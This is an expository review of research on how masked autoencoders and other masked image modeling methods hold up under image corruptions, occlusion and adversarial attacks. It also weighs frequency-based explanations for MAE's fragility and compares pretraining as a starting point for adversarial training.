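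"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" concludes that supervised training performs much worse than MAE, citing ViT-H as its example. With ViT-B, however, the supervised network does better on three of the four tests, including ImageNet-C by a clear margin. On ImageNet-C, the two methods are nearly level with ViT-L, and MAE has a large advantage only with ViT-H.

Part of this pattern is probably ordinary generalization. From ViT-B to ViT-H, the supervised networks gain only 0.8 points on clean images, while MAE gains 3.3. MAE pretraining lets the larger networks benefit from their size, so they do better on most images, including corrupted ones. That doesn't explain why MAE does worse than supervised training at ViT-B, where its clean accuracy is already higher. The supervised ViT-B trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, against 100 epochs of fine-tuning for MAE, and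 seeing more altered images may have helped it. But the larger supervised networks had a similar advantage in epochs and still did worse than MAE.

ARES-Bench reports the opposite result for ViT-B. Liu and colleagues use one minus mCE, so higher is better, and MAE scores 49.4 against 34.3 for the supervised network. The two papers report similar mCEs for MAE, 50.6 in ARES-Bench and 51.7 in He and colleagues' test, but very different ones for the supervised network, 65.7 and 45.8. The supervised network in ARES-Bench is the same weak ViT-B as in the attack tests. A ViT-B with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K has a one-minus-mCE score of 57.5, well above MAE, though it learned from over ten times as many images and their labels.

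*SupMAE* (2022) adds a comparison with DeiT, a widely used supervised recipe for ViTs. It averages the scores on the four test sets, with one minus mCE for ImageNet-C. MAE comes out 2.4 points ahead of DeiT. Applying the same average to the other baselines shows how much depends on the choice:

| Supervised ViT-B | Clean accuracy | Average of the four tests | MAE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe, ARES-Bench | 75.8 | 25.6 | 17.8 |
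| DeiT | 81.8 | 39.4 | 2.4 |
| Strong recipe, MAE paper | 82.3 | 41.6 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining, ARES-Bench | 84.6 | 50.5 | −7.1 |

(MAE itself averages 43.3 in ARES-Bench and 41.8 elsewhere. Leads are computed before rounding.)

MAE's lead shrinks steadily as the baseline's clean accuracy rises. Liu and colleagues note that scores on ImageNet-C closely follow clean accuracy, and their other results support this. Three supervised networks in ARES-Bench have almost the same clean accuracy as the MAE ViT-B. On one minus mCE, Swin-B scores 45.6, ConvNeXt-B scores 53.2 and XCiT-L, another transformer, scores 50.2, compared with 49.4 for MAE. The architectures differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but MAE's resistance to corruption looks normal for its clean accuracy.

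*A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) adds a "uniformity" loss to MAE that makes the encoder's features more diverse, and reports better results on ImageNet-C. It suggests that the loss moves classes further apart, so a corrupted image's features are less likely to fall among those of another class. But the same loss also raised a SimMIM encoder's linear-classifier accuracy on clean images from 54.3% to 61.1%, so better features in general could account for some of the gain on ImageNet-C.

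*CNS-Bench* (2025) removes two of these confounds. It compares MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO on the same architecture, using images that shift gradually further from normal, and it subtracts errors on the unshifted images when calculating corruption error. However, its supervised comparison model is pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so it still differs from the others in the amount of data as well as the method.

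### "Natural adversarial examples"

MAE's largest lead in He and colleagues' table, 35 points for ViT-H, is on ImageNet-A. This dataset consists of unmodified photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which is why an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1% on it in ARES-Bench. The creators called the images natural adversarial examples, and He and colleagues label the set "IN-Adversarial", but these names can mislead. Nobody searched for images that would fool MAE, so a high score doesn't show how well MAE would withstand such a search.

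*Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) tests the same fine-tuned models on both attacks and natural shifts, though it classes ImageNet-A as a test of adversarial robustness, alongside PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Models pretrained to remove noise or blur, sharpen low-resolution images or restore missing frequencies were generally more robust than MAE and SimMIM. Those tasks degrade the whole image, whereas MAE and SimMIM leave the visible patches intact. The adversarial results are less certain because the evaluation did not include AutoAttack.

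Adversarial training provides the clearest evidence that robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts are separate properties. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, it gives ConvNeXt-B 56.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 36.6% to 12.2% and its score on ImageNet-C from 53.2 to 38.8. Choosing a ConvNeXt-B by its ImageNet-A accuracy would therefore favor the version that is less robust to attacks. Swin-B also gets worse on both datasets after adversarial training. MAE scores much better than the benchmark's supervised ViT-B on natural shifts but is less resistant to AutoAttack. However, adversarial training improves results on ImageNet-R for many networks, and it slightly improves the weak ViT-B on ImageNet-C.

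### Blur and missing patches

Masked pretraining relates more directly to occlusion, since the encoder trains only on images with missing patches during this stage. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) tested the effect on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 400 epochs of pretraining and the same fine-tuning recipe throughout. MIM models kept more accuracy than supervised and contrastive ones when patches were removed, either at random or in order of visual importance. Averaged over three runs, this held for both ViT-S and ResNet-50, so masking is a likely cause.

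The encoder's features are consistent with this result. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) compared representations of whole and partly hidden images. The two stayed similar in MAE, but much less so in supervised networks and MoCo v3, especially when most of the image was missing. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity, but it remained higher than in a network trained from scratch.

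Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, studied a fine-tuned MAE ViT-B, mainly on ten ImageNet classes with 50 images each. They blurred the images at ten levels of severity. In a separate test, they hid the patches that received the most attention, which they identified by multiplying the network's attention matrices across layers.

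Accuracy fell only from 89.8% at the mildest blur to 80.8% at the strongest. With half of the most-attended patches hidden it was still high, and with 90% hidden it was 60.8%. To see what happened inside the network, Shrivastava and colleagues averaged the patch vectors of each image and measured the cosine similarity between the clean and damaged versions:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\langle \bar z_{\text{clean}}, \bar z_{\text{pert}}\rangle}{\|\bar z_{\text{clean}}\|_2\,\|\bar z_{\text{pert}}\|_2}.$$

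The measure equals 1 when the direction hasn't changed. It fell from 0.97 to 0.79 as blur increased, and from 0.95 with 10% of patches hidden to 0.67 with 90% hidden. At the strongest blur, it averaged about 0.92 for images the network still classified correctly and 0.29 for those it got wrong, so the measure tracks errors.

For their other measure, Shrivastava and colleagues counted the "active" features in individual attention heads, the parallel parts of a self-attention layer. Each head produces 64 features per patch, and a feature was active if it was consistently strong across clean images of a class. Most stayed active under moderate blur. Under occlusion, many stayed active until 50% to 60% of the patches were gone, and then the number dropped quickly, especially in the deeper layers.

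These experiments didn't test a supervised network under the same damage, so they don't show that masked pretraining caused the stability. Shrivastava and colleagues call their occlusion "adversarial", but it follows a fixed rule. An adversary would search for the set of patches whose removal changes the predicted class, and those need not be the ones with the most attention. On ImageNet-C, their MAE's accuracy stayed above 75% for many corruptions, including all the weather effects, but fell more steeply with noise.

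An attack can target the same kind of similarity directly. Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack did this and made a frozen MAE misclassify almost every image. Features that keep their direction under heavy blur can therefore still change direction under a much less visible perturbation.

Tolerance of missing patches also varies among MAE models. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, compared an ordinary MAE ViT-L with one that began pretraining with four layers and grew to 24 by copying its existing layers. After about 1,600 epochs, linear classifiers on the frozen encoders reached 78.8% accuracy on clean images for the ordinary network and 79.7% for the grown one. With a random half of the patches covered in ImageNet's average color, the grown network kept about 75% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary one about 52%. When only the labeled object was visible,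 the grown network reached 63.7% and the ordinary one 57.8%.

The MAE encoder lost half its accuracy when 50% of patches were covered, even though it was pretrained with 75% missing. This may be because MAE removes hidden patches from the input sequence, so its encoder never processes blank ones during pretraining, and because the classifier was trained only on features of complete images. DINOv3, whose training also includes masked prediction, kept 93% of its accuracy when only the object was visible, compared with 73% for the ordinary MAE.

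### Why tolerance of missing patches need not stop an attack

Occlusion destroys some patches and leaves the rest unchanged. Images are redundant enough that a network can cope by relying on the remaining patches. A small adversarial perturbation doesn't destroy any patches, but it can alter all of them at once, leaving the network no unchanged patches to rely on.

Consider a simple classifier that averages the evidence from $N$ patches:

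$$m(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} m_p(x_p).$$

Suppose a classifier averages the evidence from the visible patches and classifies the image correctly when this mean, $m$, is positive. If every patch contributes evidence of 1, removing half of them leaves $m$ at 1, so the occlusion has no effect. Now suppose that a small perturbation can lower the evidence from any one patch by 1.1. Perturbing every patch this way brings $m$ to −0.1, and the classifier fails. Having more patches doesn't prevent this, because the evidence from all of them falls by the same amount.

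MAE's loss doesn't limit how sharply a ViT's features respond to slight changes in the visible patches, and PGD exploits that sensitivity. MAE can therefore stay accurate with half of an image hidden and still be, as Huang and colleagues found, the weakest of five classifiers under PGD.

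## Measurements of what the models rely on

Huang and colleagues argue that MAE is vulnerable to attack because predicting raw pixels makes a network depend on the medium and high frequencies of an image, where ordinary attacks put much of their energy. BEiT and PeCo predict codes that summarize whole patches, which should make them less dependent on fine detail. There is fairly good evidence that MAE depends on finer detail, but much weaker evidence that this dependence makes it vulnerable.

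### Frequencies in an image

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each made of regularly alternating light and dark stripes. A pattern's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the brightness of a sky or the rough form of a dog, while high frequencies carry fur, fabric and camera noise, and sharp edges contain both. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes repeat 112 times, and a pattern that repeats once per 16-pixel patch has a frequency of 14.

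The Fourier transform finds the strength and position of each wave. For one color channel $x$ it is

$$X(u,v)=\sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(um+vn)/224},$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the repetitions down and across. A low-pass filter keeps the waves whose frequency $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is at most some radius $r$, deletes the rest and transforms the result back, which gives a blurred image.

Huang and colleagues argue, as Bao and colleagues did, that predicting pixels makes a network use capacity on textures and noise that aren't needed to recognize a picture. This is plausible but not obvious, because squared pixel error equals the sum of squared errors over all frequencies, up to a constant (Parseval's theorem), and low frequencies are by far the strongest in photographs. Coarse content therefore accounts for most of the possible pixel error, although normalizing each patch's pixels, as MAE often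 does, shifts some of the weight toward detail.

### Filtering and gradients

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues applied low-pass filters of different radii to random ImageNet validation images and measured the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers. MAE did worse on the filtered images than BEiT, PeCo and the supervised network. Since MAE beats the supervised network on intact images, filtering must have reduced its accuracy more. However, filtered images are also unfamiliar to the classifiers, so the result partly measures tolerance of blur, which fine-tuning can affect.

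Their other test measures sensitivity to small changes, which is closer to what an attacker exploits. They converted each image with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves, and computed the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each coefficient $C(u,v)$:

$$S(u,v)=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial C(u,v)}\right|.$$

A large value means that a slight change in that wave would greatly change the loss. MAE's heat map was brighter than the others at medium and high frequencies. The two tests work differently, so their agreement lends the result some support, even though each test used only one fine-tuned network per method.

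Adversarial training moves networks the opposite way, toward lower frequencies. In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues gave each network a frequency-bias score, based on how its accuracy grows as a low-pass filter lets in more detail. A higher score means the network relies on higher frequencies. Adversarial training lowered the score of ViT-B from 28.5 to 21.3 and also lowered the scores of the other architectures. But among networks without adversarial training, the score is a poor guide to robustness. ViT-B, Swin-B and XCiT-L score 28.5, 28.1 and 28.6, yet ViTs resist large perturbations best, while the other two lose accuracy faster. MAE's weakness appears in comparisons between normally trained networks, where the score is least informative.

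### Masked and contrastive networks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, reached a similar view of masked pretraining without studying adversarial attacks. They mainly compared two ViT-B networks, one pretrained with MoCo v3 and one with SimMIM. When they added random noise within a narrow frequency band, high-frequency noise hurt SimMIM much more than MoCo v3. SimMIM's attention also stayed local, whereas MoCo v3's later layers attended to whole objects. Fine-tuning shrank these differences considerably but did not reverse them, and Huang and colleagues' attack results come from fine-tuned networks.

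Park and colleagues also applied a Fourier transform to the networks' internal features and found more high-frequency content in SimMIM. The features lie on a grid of 14 by 14 patches, so the transform can register at most 7 repetitions across the image, which is a low frequency for the image itself. The noise experiment is therefore the better comparison with Huang and colleagues' tests.

The larger problem is that these results compare masked pretraining with contrastive pretraining, while the hypothesis is about the difference between predicting pixels and predicting codes. Park and colleagues found that attention was local in BEiT, which predicts codes, as well as in MAE and SimMIM, which predict pixels. Locality therefore seems to come with masking in general, and it can't explain why MAE does so much worse than BEiT under PGD.

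Work on shape and texture is even less settled. Researchers often test these preferences with Stylized ImageNet, which replaces an image's textures with those of paintings and leaves the shapes. Low frequencies carry much of an object's shape and high frequencies much of its texture, so the frequency account predicts that MAE should lean toward texture. Published comparisons agree only in part:

- Park and colleagues found MoCo v3 more shape-biased than a supervised network, and SimMIM more texture-biased.
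- *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* also puts MoCo v3 ahead of MAE on shape, but puts the supervised network last. It adds that longer training pushes masked models toward texture.
- *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that masked pretraining tends to increase shape bias after fine-tuning.

Contrastive networks rely on shape more than masked networks do, but it is unclear whether masked networks rely on it less than supervised ones. Shape bias is a poor guide to robustness. In ARES-Bench, the MAE ViT-B correctly classifies 20.2% of Stylized ImageNet images, close to the 22.2% for the adversarially trained ViT-B and well above the 10.9% for the weak supervised one. Under attack, however, MAE is far less accurate than the adversarially trained model.

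### Where attacks put their energy

Even if MAE depends more on fine detail, that alone would not show that attacks exploit this dependence. PGD has no fixed frequency. It follows the gradient of the network it attacks, so its perturbations partly reflect that network's sensitivities. How much a small attack can raise the loss depends on the total size of the gradients, regardless of their frequency. A network with equally large gradients concentrated on coarse patterns could be just as easy to fool.

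A network that uses fine detail should have larger gradients, because high frequencies in photographs are faint and the network has to amplify them before they can affect its decision. Huang and colleagues don't give this reason. A change of one color step is only 2% of the variation in a pattern that varies by 50 steps, but it is half of the variation in a texture that varies by two. On this version of the hypothesis, MAE is fragile because it uses weak signals, and measuring the total size of its gradients would test this more directly than mapping where they fall.

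Studies of adversarial perturbations give mixed support to the claim that attacks favor high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations against a normally trained network contain more high-frequency energy than natural images do, but that removing high frequencies from the input doesn't make a network robust. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that the perturbations' frequency distribution depends on the dataset and differs sharply between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), it also depends on the network's frequency bias. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on data but still treat attacks on natural images as generally medium- and high-frequency signals.

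In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked the vision transformers ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B, then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters. If the damage lay mainly in high frequencies, a strong filter should have made attacked and clean images about equally easy to classify. This happened for convolutional networks. For transformers on CIFAR-10, an accuracy gap of 10 to 20 points between clean and attacked images remained even at low frequencies, so coarse parts of the perturbation did some of the harm. The study used datasets of small images, whose "low" and "high" frequencies don't correspond neatly to the same bands on ImageNet.

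*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined ImageNet, averaging the spectra of PGD perturbations at 4/255 for three classifiers: a standard ViT-B, an adversarially trained ViT-B, and a linear classifier on the features of an image-generating diffusion model. Of the three, the standard ViT-B relied most on medium frequencies. The analysis rescales each spectrum to the same range, so it compares the shapes of the spectra, not how strongly the networks respond. On ImageNet, ViTs therefore seem more likely to be vulnerable at medium frequencies than at high ones, but neither study includes a MIM model, so they don't test whether MAE is unusual.

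### Evenness and drift

Another idea, from Huang and colleagues, is that predicting pixels makes MAE a more "homogeneous" learner, one that treats all regions of an image alike. They noticed this in pictures of PGD perturbations, where the important object was visible for the supervised network and MoCo v3 but hard to make out for MAE.

They supported this with the variance of the perturbations across pixels, which was 1.54 for MAE, 1.66 for PeCo, 1.69 for BEiT, 1.77 for the supervised network and 1.84 for MoCo v3 (all times 10⁻⁴). MAE's value is 13% below the supervised network's, but the paper doesn't report how much the values vary across images. Low variance also doesn't necessarily mean that a perturbation is even. If every color value moves up or down by the full budget at random, the perturbation covers the image evenly and its variance is as high as it can be. Restricting the same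 changes to half the image halves the variance. The measure works as intended only if it compares the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, and the paper doesn't specify whether it does.

The ranking is still notable because it exactly matches the five networks' order under AutoAttack at 0.5/255, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But PGD produces a different order, and with this many attacks and budgets to compare, one exact match is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison.

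A further test compares the class token with the patch tokens. Let the rows of $A$ hold the class token's vectors for a batch of 256 images, and let $B$ hold the vectors of one patch position for the same images. With $K=AA^{\top}$ and $L=BB^{\top}$, centered kernel alignment is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC measures how far the similarities between images in $K$ and $L$ rise and fall together. A high value means that both tokens group the images in much the same way. Values were high for BEiT and MAE, especially in blocks 7 to 9, and lower and more uneven for the supervised network and MoCo v3. PeCo resembled BEiT. Whatever this says about masked pretraining, it can't account for MAE's particular weakness, because the sturdier BEiT and PeCo share the property.

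Park and colleagues use the word "homogeneity" for nearly the opposite finding. They found that the patch tokens of a single image were more alike in MoCo v3's later layers than in SimMIM's. The two results can both be true, because Park and colleagues compared patches within an image before fine-tuning, while the other result concerns how tokens arrange different images. Still, homogeneity is a poor basis for explaining robustness until researchers agree on which networks have it.

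In the last three blocks, attacks disturb MAE's features much more than BEiT's or PeCo's, and this drift looks more specific. Huang and colleagues add in their supplement that networks from different pretraining methods have similar representations in their early layers, so the important differences may well arise in later ones.

Park and colleagues reset some pretrained blocks before fine-tuning and found that resetting the early blocks of SimMIM lowered its accuracy a lot, while resetting the late ones lowered it little. They attribute this to SimMIM having only a linear prediction layer, so that its last blocks act as a decoder and are of little use for classification. BEiT also has a linear prediction layer, while MAE has a separate decoder. If they are right, fine-tuning should rewrite the last blocks more in BEiT than in MAE, which conflicts with Huang and colleagues' suggestion that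 it rewrites them most in MAE.

The drift may also be a symptom of MAE's fragility. Attacks fool MAE more often than BEiT or PeCo, and changing a classifier's decision generally requires changing its final features. The less robust network should therefore show larger deviations near the output, whatever the cause of its fragility. Comparing the networks only on images where the attack failed against all three would help show whether the drift is a cause or a symptom.

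### Changing the target

All of these measurements are correlations. The closest thing to a causal test is an experiment in which Huang and colleagues changed MAE's loss and then attacked the resulting classifier. They kept the pixel loss and added a perceptual loss like that of PeCo's tokenizer, here using the features $f_l$ of the original image $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in four blocks of a small pretrained network, ViT-Tiny:

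$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pixel}} + \sum_{l\in\{3,6,9,12\}} \big\| f_l(x) - f_l(\hat{x}) \big\|_2^2 .$$

| Dataset and budget | Pretraining loss | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | pixels | 83.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | pixels and perceptual | 83.9 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| Textures (DTD), 4/255 | pixels | 72.4 | 39.4 | 43.4 | 5.2 |
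| Textures (DTD), 4/255 | pixels and perceptual | 75.9 | 42.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 |
| Birds (CUB200), 4/255 | pixels | 81.8 | 17.8 | 23.4 | 0.2 |
| Birds (CUB200), 4/255 | pixels and perceptual | 82.1 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 3.9 |

(Accuracy in percent. The budgets apply to PGD and AutoAttack.)

Changing the pretraining target raises every score, including clean accuracy. On ImageNet, MAE with this change scores 9.3% under PGD, about level with the supervised network's 8.8%, and 2.3% under AutoAttack, higher than any of the five original classifiers at that budget. This is good evidence that the pretraining target affects robustness after fine-tuning.

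The experiment is much weaker evidence about frequency. The pixel loss remains at full weight, so the network still has to predict fine detail. The experiment also trains the network to match another pretrained network's features, which passes on some of what that network learned, possibly including information from class labels. Huang and colleagues don't report repeating their filtering and gradient tests on the new model. Those tests would have shown whether its dependence on fine detail fell.

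BEiT and PeCo offer a similar comparison, since both predict codes and differ mainly in that PeCo trains its tokenizer with a perceptual loss. Under PGD at 1/255, PeCo leads BEiT by 6.2 points, while BEiT leads MAE by 5.0. The choice of code can therefore matter as much as the choice between codes and pixels, so the division of targets into "pixel" and "semantic" is too coarse. But PeCo doesn't keep this lead under AutoAttack, so the benefit of perceptual information is less certain here than in the modified MAE.

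### Fine detail without masking

If learning to predict fine detail makes a network fragile, other tasks that require predicting fine detail should too. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* includes a test of this, although it was designed for another purpose. For super-resolution, the researchers shrank each image eightfold, enlarged it again and trained a ViT-B to restore what was lost, which is almost entirely high-frequency detail. Deblurring also restores mainly high frequencies. Denoising involves the whole spectrum, and in masked frequency modeling the network predicts either the high or the low frequencies from the rest.

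| ViT-B pretraining | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised from scratch) | 81.8 | 46.3 | 21.2 |
| MAE | 82.9 | 38.9 | 11.2 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 46.1 | 21.5 |
| Deblurring | 81.7 | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| Denoising | 82.7 | 47.6 | 24.3 |
| Masked frequencies | 83.1 | 47.7 | 24.4 |

(Accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.)

MAE is again the weakest, with about half the supervised network's accuracy under PGD. Super-resolution does no harm, although it depends on fine detail more than any other task in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Its loss also gives detail more relative weight than MAE's, because it adds up the errors at each frequency without squaring them, so the strong low frequencies dominate less. Predicting high frequencies is evidently not enough to produce MAE's weakness.

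The frequency account still has some support, since models pretrained on the two tasks that restore mostly high frequencies score lower under PGD than models pretrained on the two that cover the whole spectrum. But the gap between super-resolution and MAE is larger, which suggests that something else about MAE matters. It may be that MAE leaves the visible patches intact, so the encoder never has to process unreliable input.

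The same results weaken the case that large fine-tuning learning rates reduce robustness. The ViT-B recipe scaled the learning rate by 0.8 per block, which leaves the bottom block with about 7% of the top rate, more than the usual factors for BEiT and MAE would. Even so, the super-resolution network was no more fragile than the supervised one. MAE's own run used its official code and may have differed in other ways, and none of these networks was tested with AutoAttack. The pattern disappears with a ResNet-50, where accuracy under PGD is 2.1% for SimMIM, 1.9% for super-resolution and 3.4% for training from scratch. The cause of MAE's unusual weakness may be specific to ViTs.

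The most direct test of the frequency hypothesis is to remove high frequencies from MAE's target and change nothing else. *PixMIM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes close. It passes the target image through a low-pass filter of radius 40, so that the network no longer has to predict the finest detail, but it also replaces MAE's random cropping with a method that keeps more of the main object. With both changes, shape bias rose and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 51.7% to 49.9%. In shorter runs, the filter alone left fine-tuned accuracy unchanged at 82.8% and raised that of a linear classifier from 61.5% to 62.7%, so predicting the discarded detail did not improve clean accuracy.

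Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the cropping in their robustness tests, and they ran no adversarial attacks. An experiment that changed only the filter, fine-tuned both networks with the same recipe and attacked them with AutoAttack at 0.5/255 would show whether high-frequency targets cause MAE's weakness. They saw no loss of clean accuracy from the filter, so any gain in robustness would come with little or no loss of accuracy.

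## Comparisons of starting points for adversarial training

MAE could still be a useful starting point for adversarial training, even though it is fragile after ordinary fine-tuning. Three ImageNet studies each tested masked pretraining by adversarially training one architecture from different initial weights. Two found that masked pretraining helps, in one case by 15 points, and the third found no benefit. But the studies differ so much in training length, architecture and number of test images that their results may well be compatible.

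### Three studies on ImageNet

You and colleagues trained a ViT-B adversarially for 20 epochs, using a recipe that Mo, Wu and colleagues published in 2022. The network reached 19.50% accuracy under AutoAttack when it started from random weights and 34.56% when it started from MAE weights, and its clean accuracy was also almost 13 points higher with MAE. You and colleagues wanted a benchmark for their own denoising defense, not the best starting point, and they kept the schedule short so that both methods would take about the same time to train.

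In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) propose a version of MAE with adversarial perturbations in its input. The early steps of their ablation compare ordinary starting points. Their ViT-S reached 31.40% accuracy under AutoAttack from random weights, 33.70% from supervised ImageNet weights and 35.64% from MAE weights. None of the other ImageNet studies compares masked and supervised pretraining on the same images.

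In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B from random weights, from supervised ImageNet-21K weights and from SimMIM weights. They chose SimMIM over MAE because SimMIM works with Swin, which did better than ViT in their adversarial training. They also trained a ViT-B from random weights and from CLIP's image encoder.

| Study | Network | Starting weights | Epochs | Attack steps | Augmentation | Test images | Clean | AutoAttack |
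|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | ViT-B | random | 20 | 5 | Mo recipe | 5,000 | 57.0 | 19.5 |
| | ViT-B | MAE | 20 | 5 | Mo recipe | 5,000 | 69.7 | 34.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | ViT-S | random | 100 | 1 | strong | 5,000 | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| | ViT-S | supervised, ImageNet | 100 | 1 | strong | 5,000 | 67.0 | 33.7 |
| | ViT-S | MAE | 100 | 1 | strong | 5,000 | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-B | random | 300 | 3 | strong | 1,000 | 76.6 | 57.3 |
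| | Swin-B | supervised, ImageNet-21K | 100* | 3 | strong | 1,000 | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| | Swin-B | SimMIM | 100* | 3 | strong | 1,000 | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| | ViT-B | random | 300 | 3 | strong | 1,000 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| | ViT-B | CLIP | 100* | 3 | strong | 1,000 | 69.0 | 42.8 |

(Accuracy in percent, with a budget of 4/255. Strong augmentation includes Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions. *Inferred: the paper gives 300 epochs for networks without pretraining and discusses the ImageNet-21K network at its 100th epoch.)

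You et al. used a version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. This doesn't affect the comparison within their study.

Liu and colleagues also tracked accuracy under ten-step PGD during training. The Swin-B that started from ImageNet-21K weights improved much faster than the one that started from random weights, and by epoch 100 it was about as robust as the randomly initialized network was at the end. The pretrained network's clean accuracy fell at first and then only partly recovered, which they attributed to forgetting. The curve for SimMIM initialization stayed close to the one for random initialization, and they concluded that SimMIM's features don't help adversarial training.

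That conclusion is less certain than it looks. If the SimMIM run did last 100 epochs, it came within 1.4 points of the run from random weights in a third of the time. The close curves suggest that SimMIM gave no head start, but the learning rate falls over the course of each run, so by epoch 100 it would have fallen further in the SimMIM run than in the longer one. A 100-epoch run from random weights would show whether SimMIM saved any training, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

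### Sampling error

A robust accuracy measured on a sample of images is only an estimate. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the sample contains $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43/1000}$, or about 1.6 points, for a score near 57% on 1,000 images, and about 0.7 points for a score near 35% on 5,000 images. If two networks were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$.

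| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 20 epochs: MAE minus random | 15.1 | 0.9 | 17.2 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs: MAE minus random | 4.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs: supervised minus random | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs: MAE minus supervised | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Swin-B: ImageNet-21K minus random | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Swin-B: SimMIM minus random | −1.4 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
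| ViT-B: CLIP minus random | −6.9 | 2.2 | −3.1 |

Both of MAE's gains over random weights, and CLIP's loss, are well beyond the usual threshold of about two standard errors. MAE's lead over supervised weights is borderline. The differences among the three Swin-B networks could easily be due to chance. The ImageNet-21K start leads the random start by 0.1 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 1.0 under 100-step PGD.

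These standard errors are probably too large, because the networks within each study were almost certainly tested on the same images. Some images are easy for every network and others are hard for every network, and neither kind helps to tell two networks apart. A paired test uses only the images on which they disagree. Suppose that $b$ images survive the attack only with network A and $c$ only with network B. McNemar's test then uses

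$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

which plays the same role as the last column of the table.

For MAE and supervised weights, $b-c$ is 97 images out of 5,000. If the two networks disagreed on 20% of the images, $z$ would be about 3.1, so the lead would no longer be borderline. For SimMIM and random weights, the difference is only 14 images out of 1,000. It would reach two standard errors only if the networks disagreed on fewer than 5% of the images, which is unlikely given their different starting points. Neither paper reports how often its networks disagree, so the published scores are not enough to run the paired test.

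A paired test does not account for variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S three times using their own pretraining method and one-step adversarial training, and accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. If other starting points are equally stable, a gap of 1.9 points is too large to be explained by this variation. But one-step adversarial training can fail abruptly, as it did in another row of the same ablation, and three successful runs give little evidence of how often that happens.

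Without pairing, a 95% interval for the effect of SimMIM in ARES-Bench runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 2.9. This uncertainty matters for the apparent conflict between the studies because the interval excludes a gain of 15 points on Swin-B but includes a modest benefit.

### Short and long training

Training length best explains why the results differ. Pretrained weights beat random weights by 15.1 points after 20 epochs in You and colleagues' test of MAE, and by 7.3 points after 50 epochs in Singh and colleagues' test of supervised weights. After 100 epochs, Xu and colleagues found an advantage of 4.2 points for MAE and 2.3 for supervised weights. In ARES-Bench, where training from random weights lasted 300 epochs, neither ImageNet-21K nor SimMIM pretraining had a clear advantage.

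These studies differ in other ways, so the trend could be partly a coincidence, but results for plain ViTs at 300 epochs fit it. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of published results, Liu and colleagues' ViT-S reached 43.7% from random weights, and Singh and colleagues' ViT-S reached 44.0% from supervised weights. For ViT-B, the figures are 49.7% and 50.3%. The recipes aren't identical, and the ARES-Bench scores have standard errors of about 1.6 points, but an advantage as large as the one at 50 epochs would probably still be visible.

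The randomly initialized ViT-B in You and colleagues' experiment was far from fully trained. It reached 19.5% after 20 epochs, while the one in ARES-Bench reached 49.7% after 300. The longer schedule and different recipe together added about 30 points, twice as much as MAE did. The experiment therefore shows that MAE gives a large head start, but not how much of it would remain if both networks were trained to their limits.

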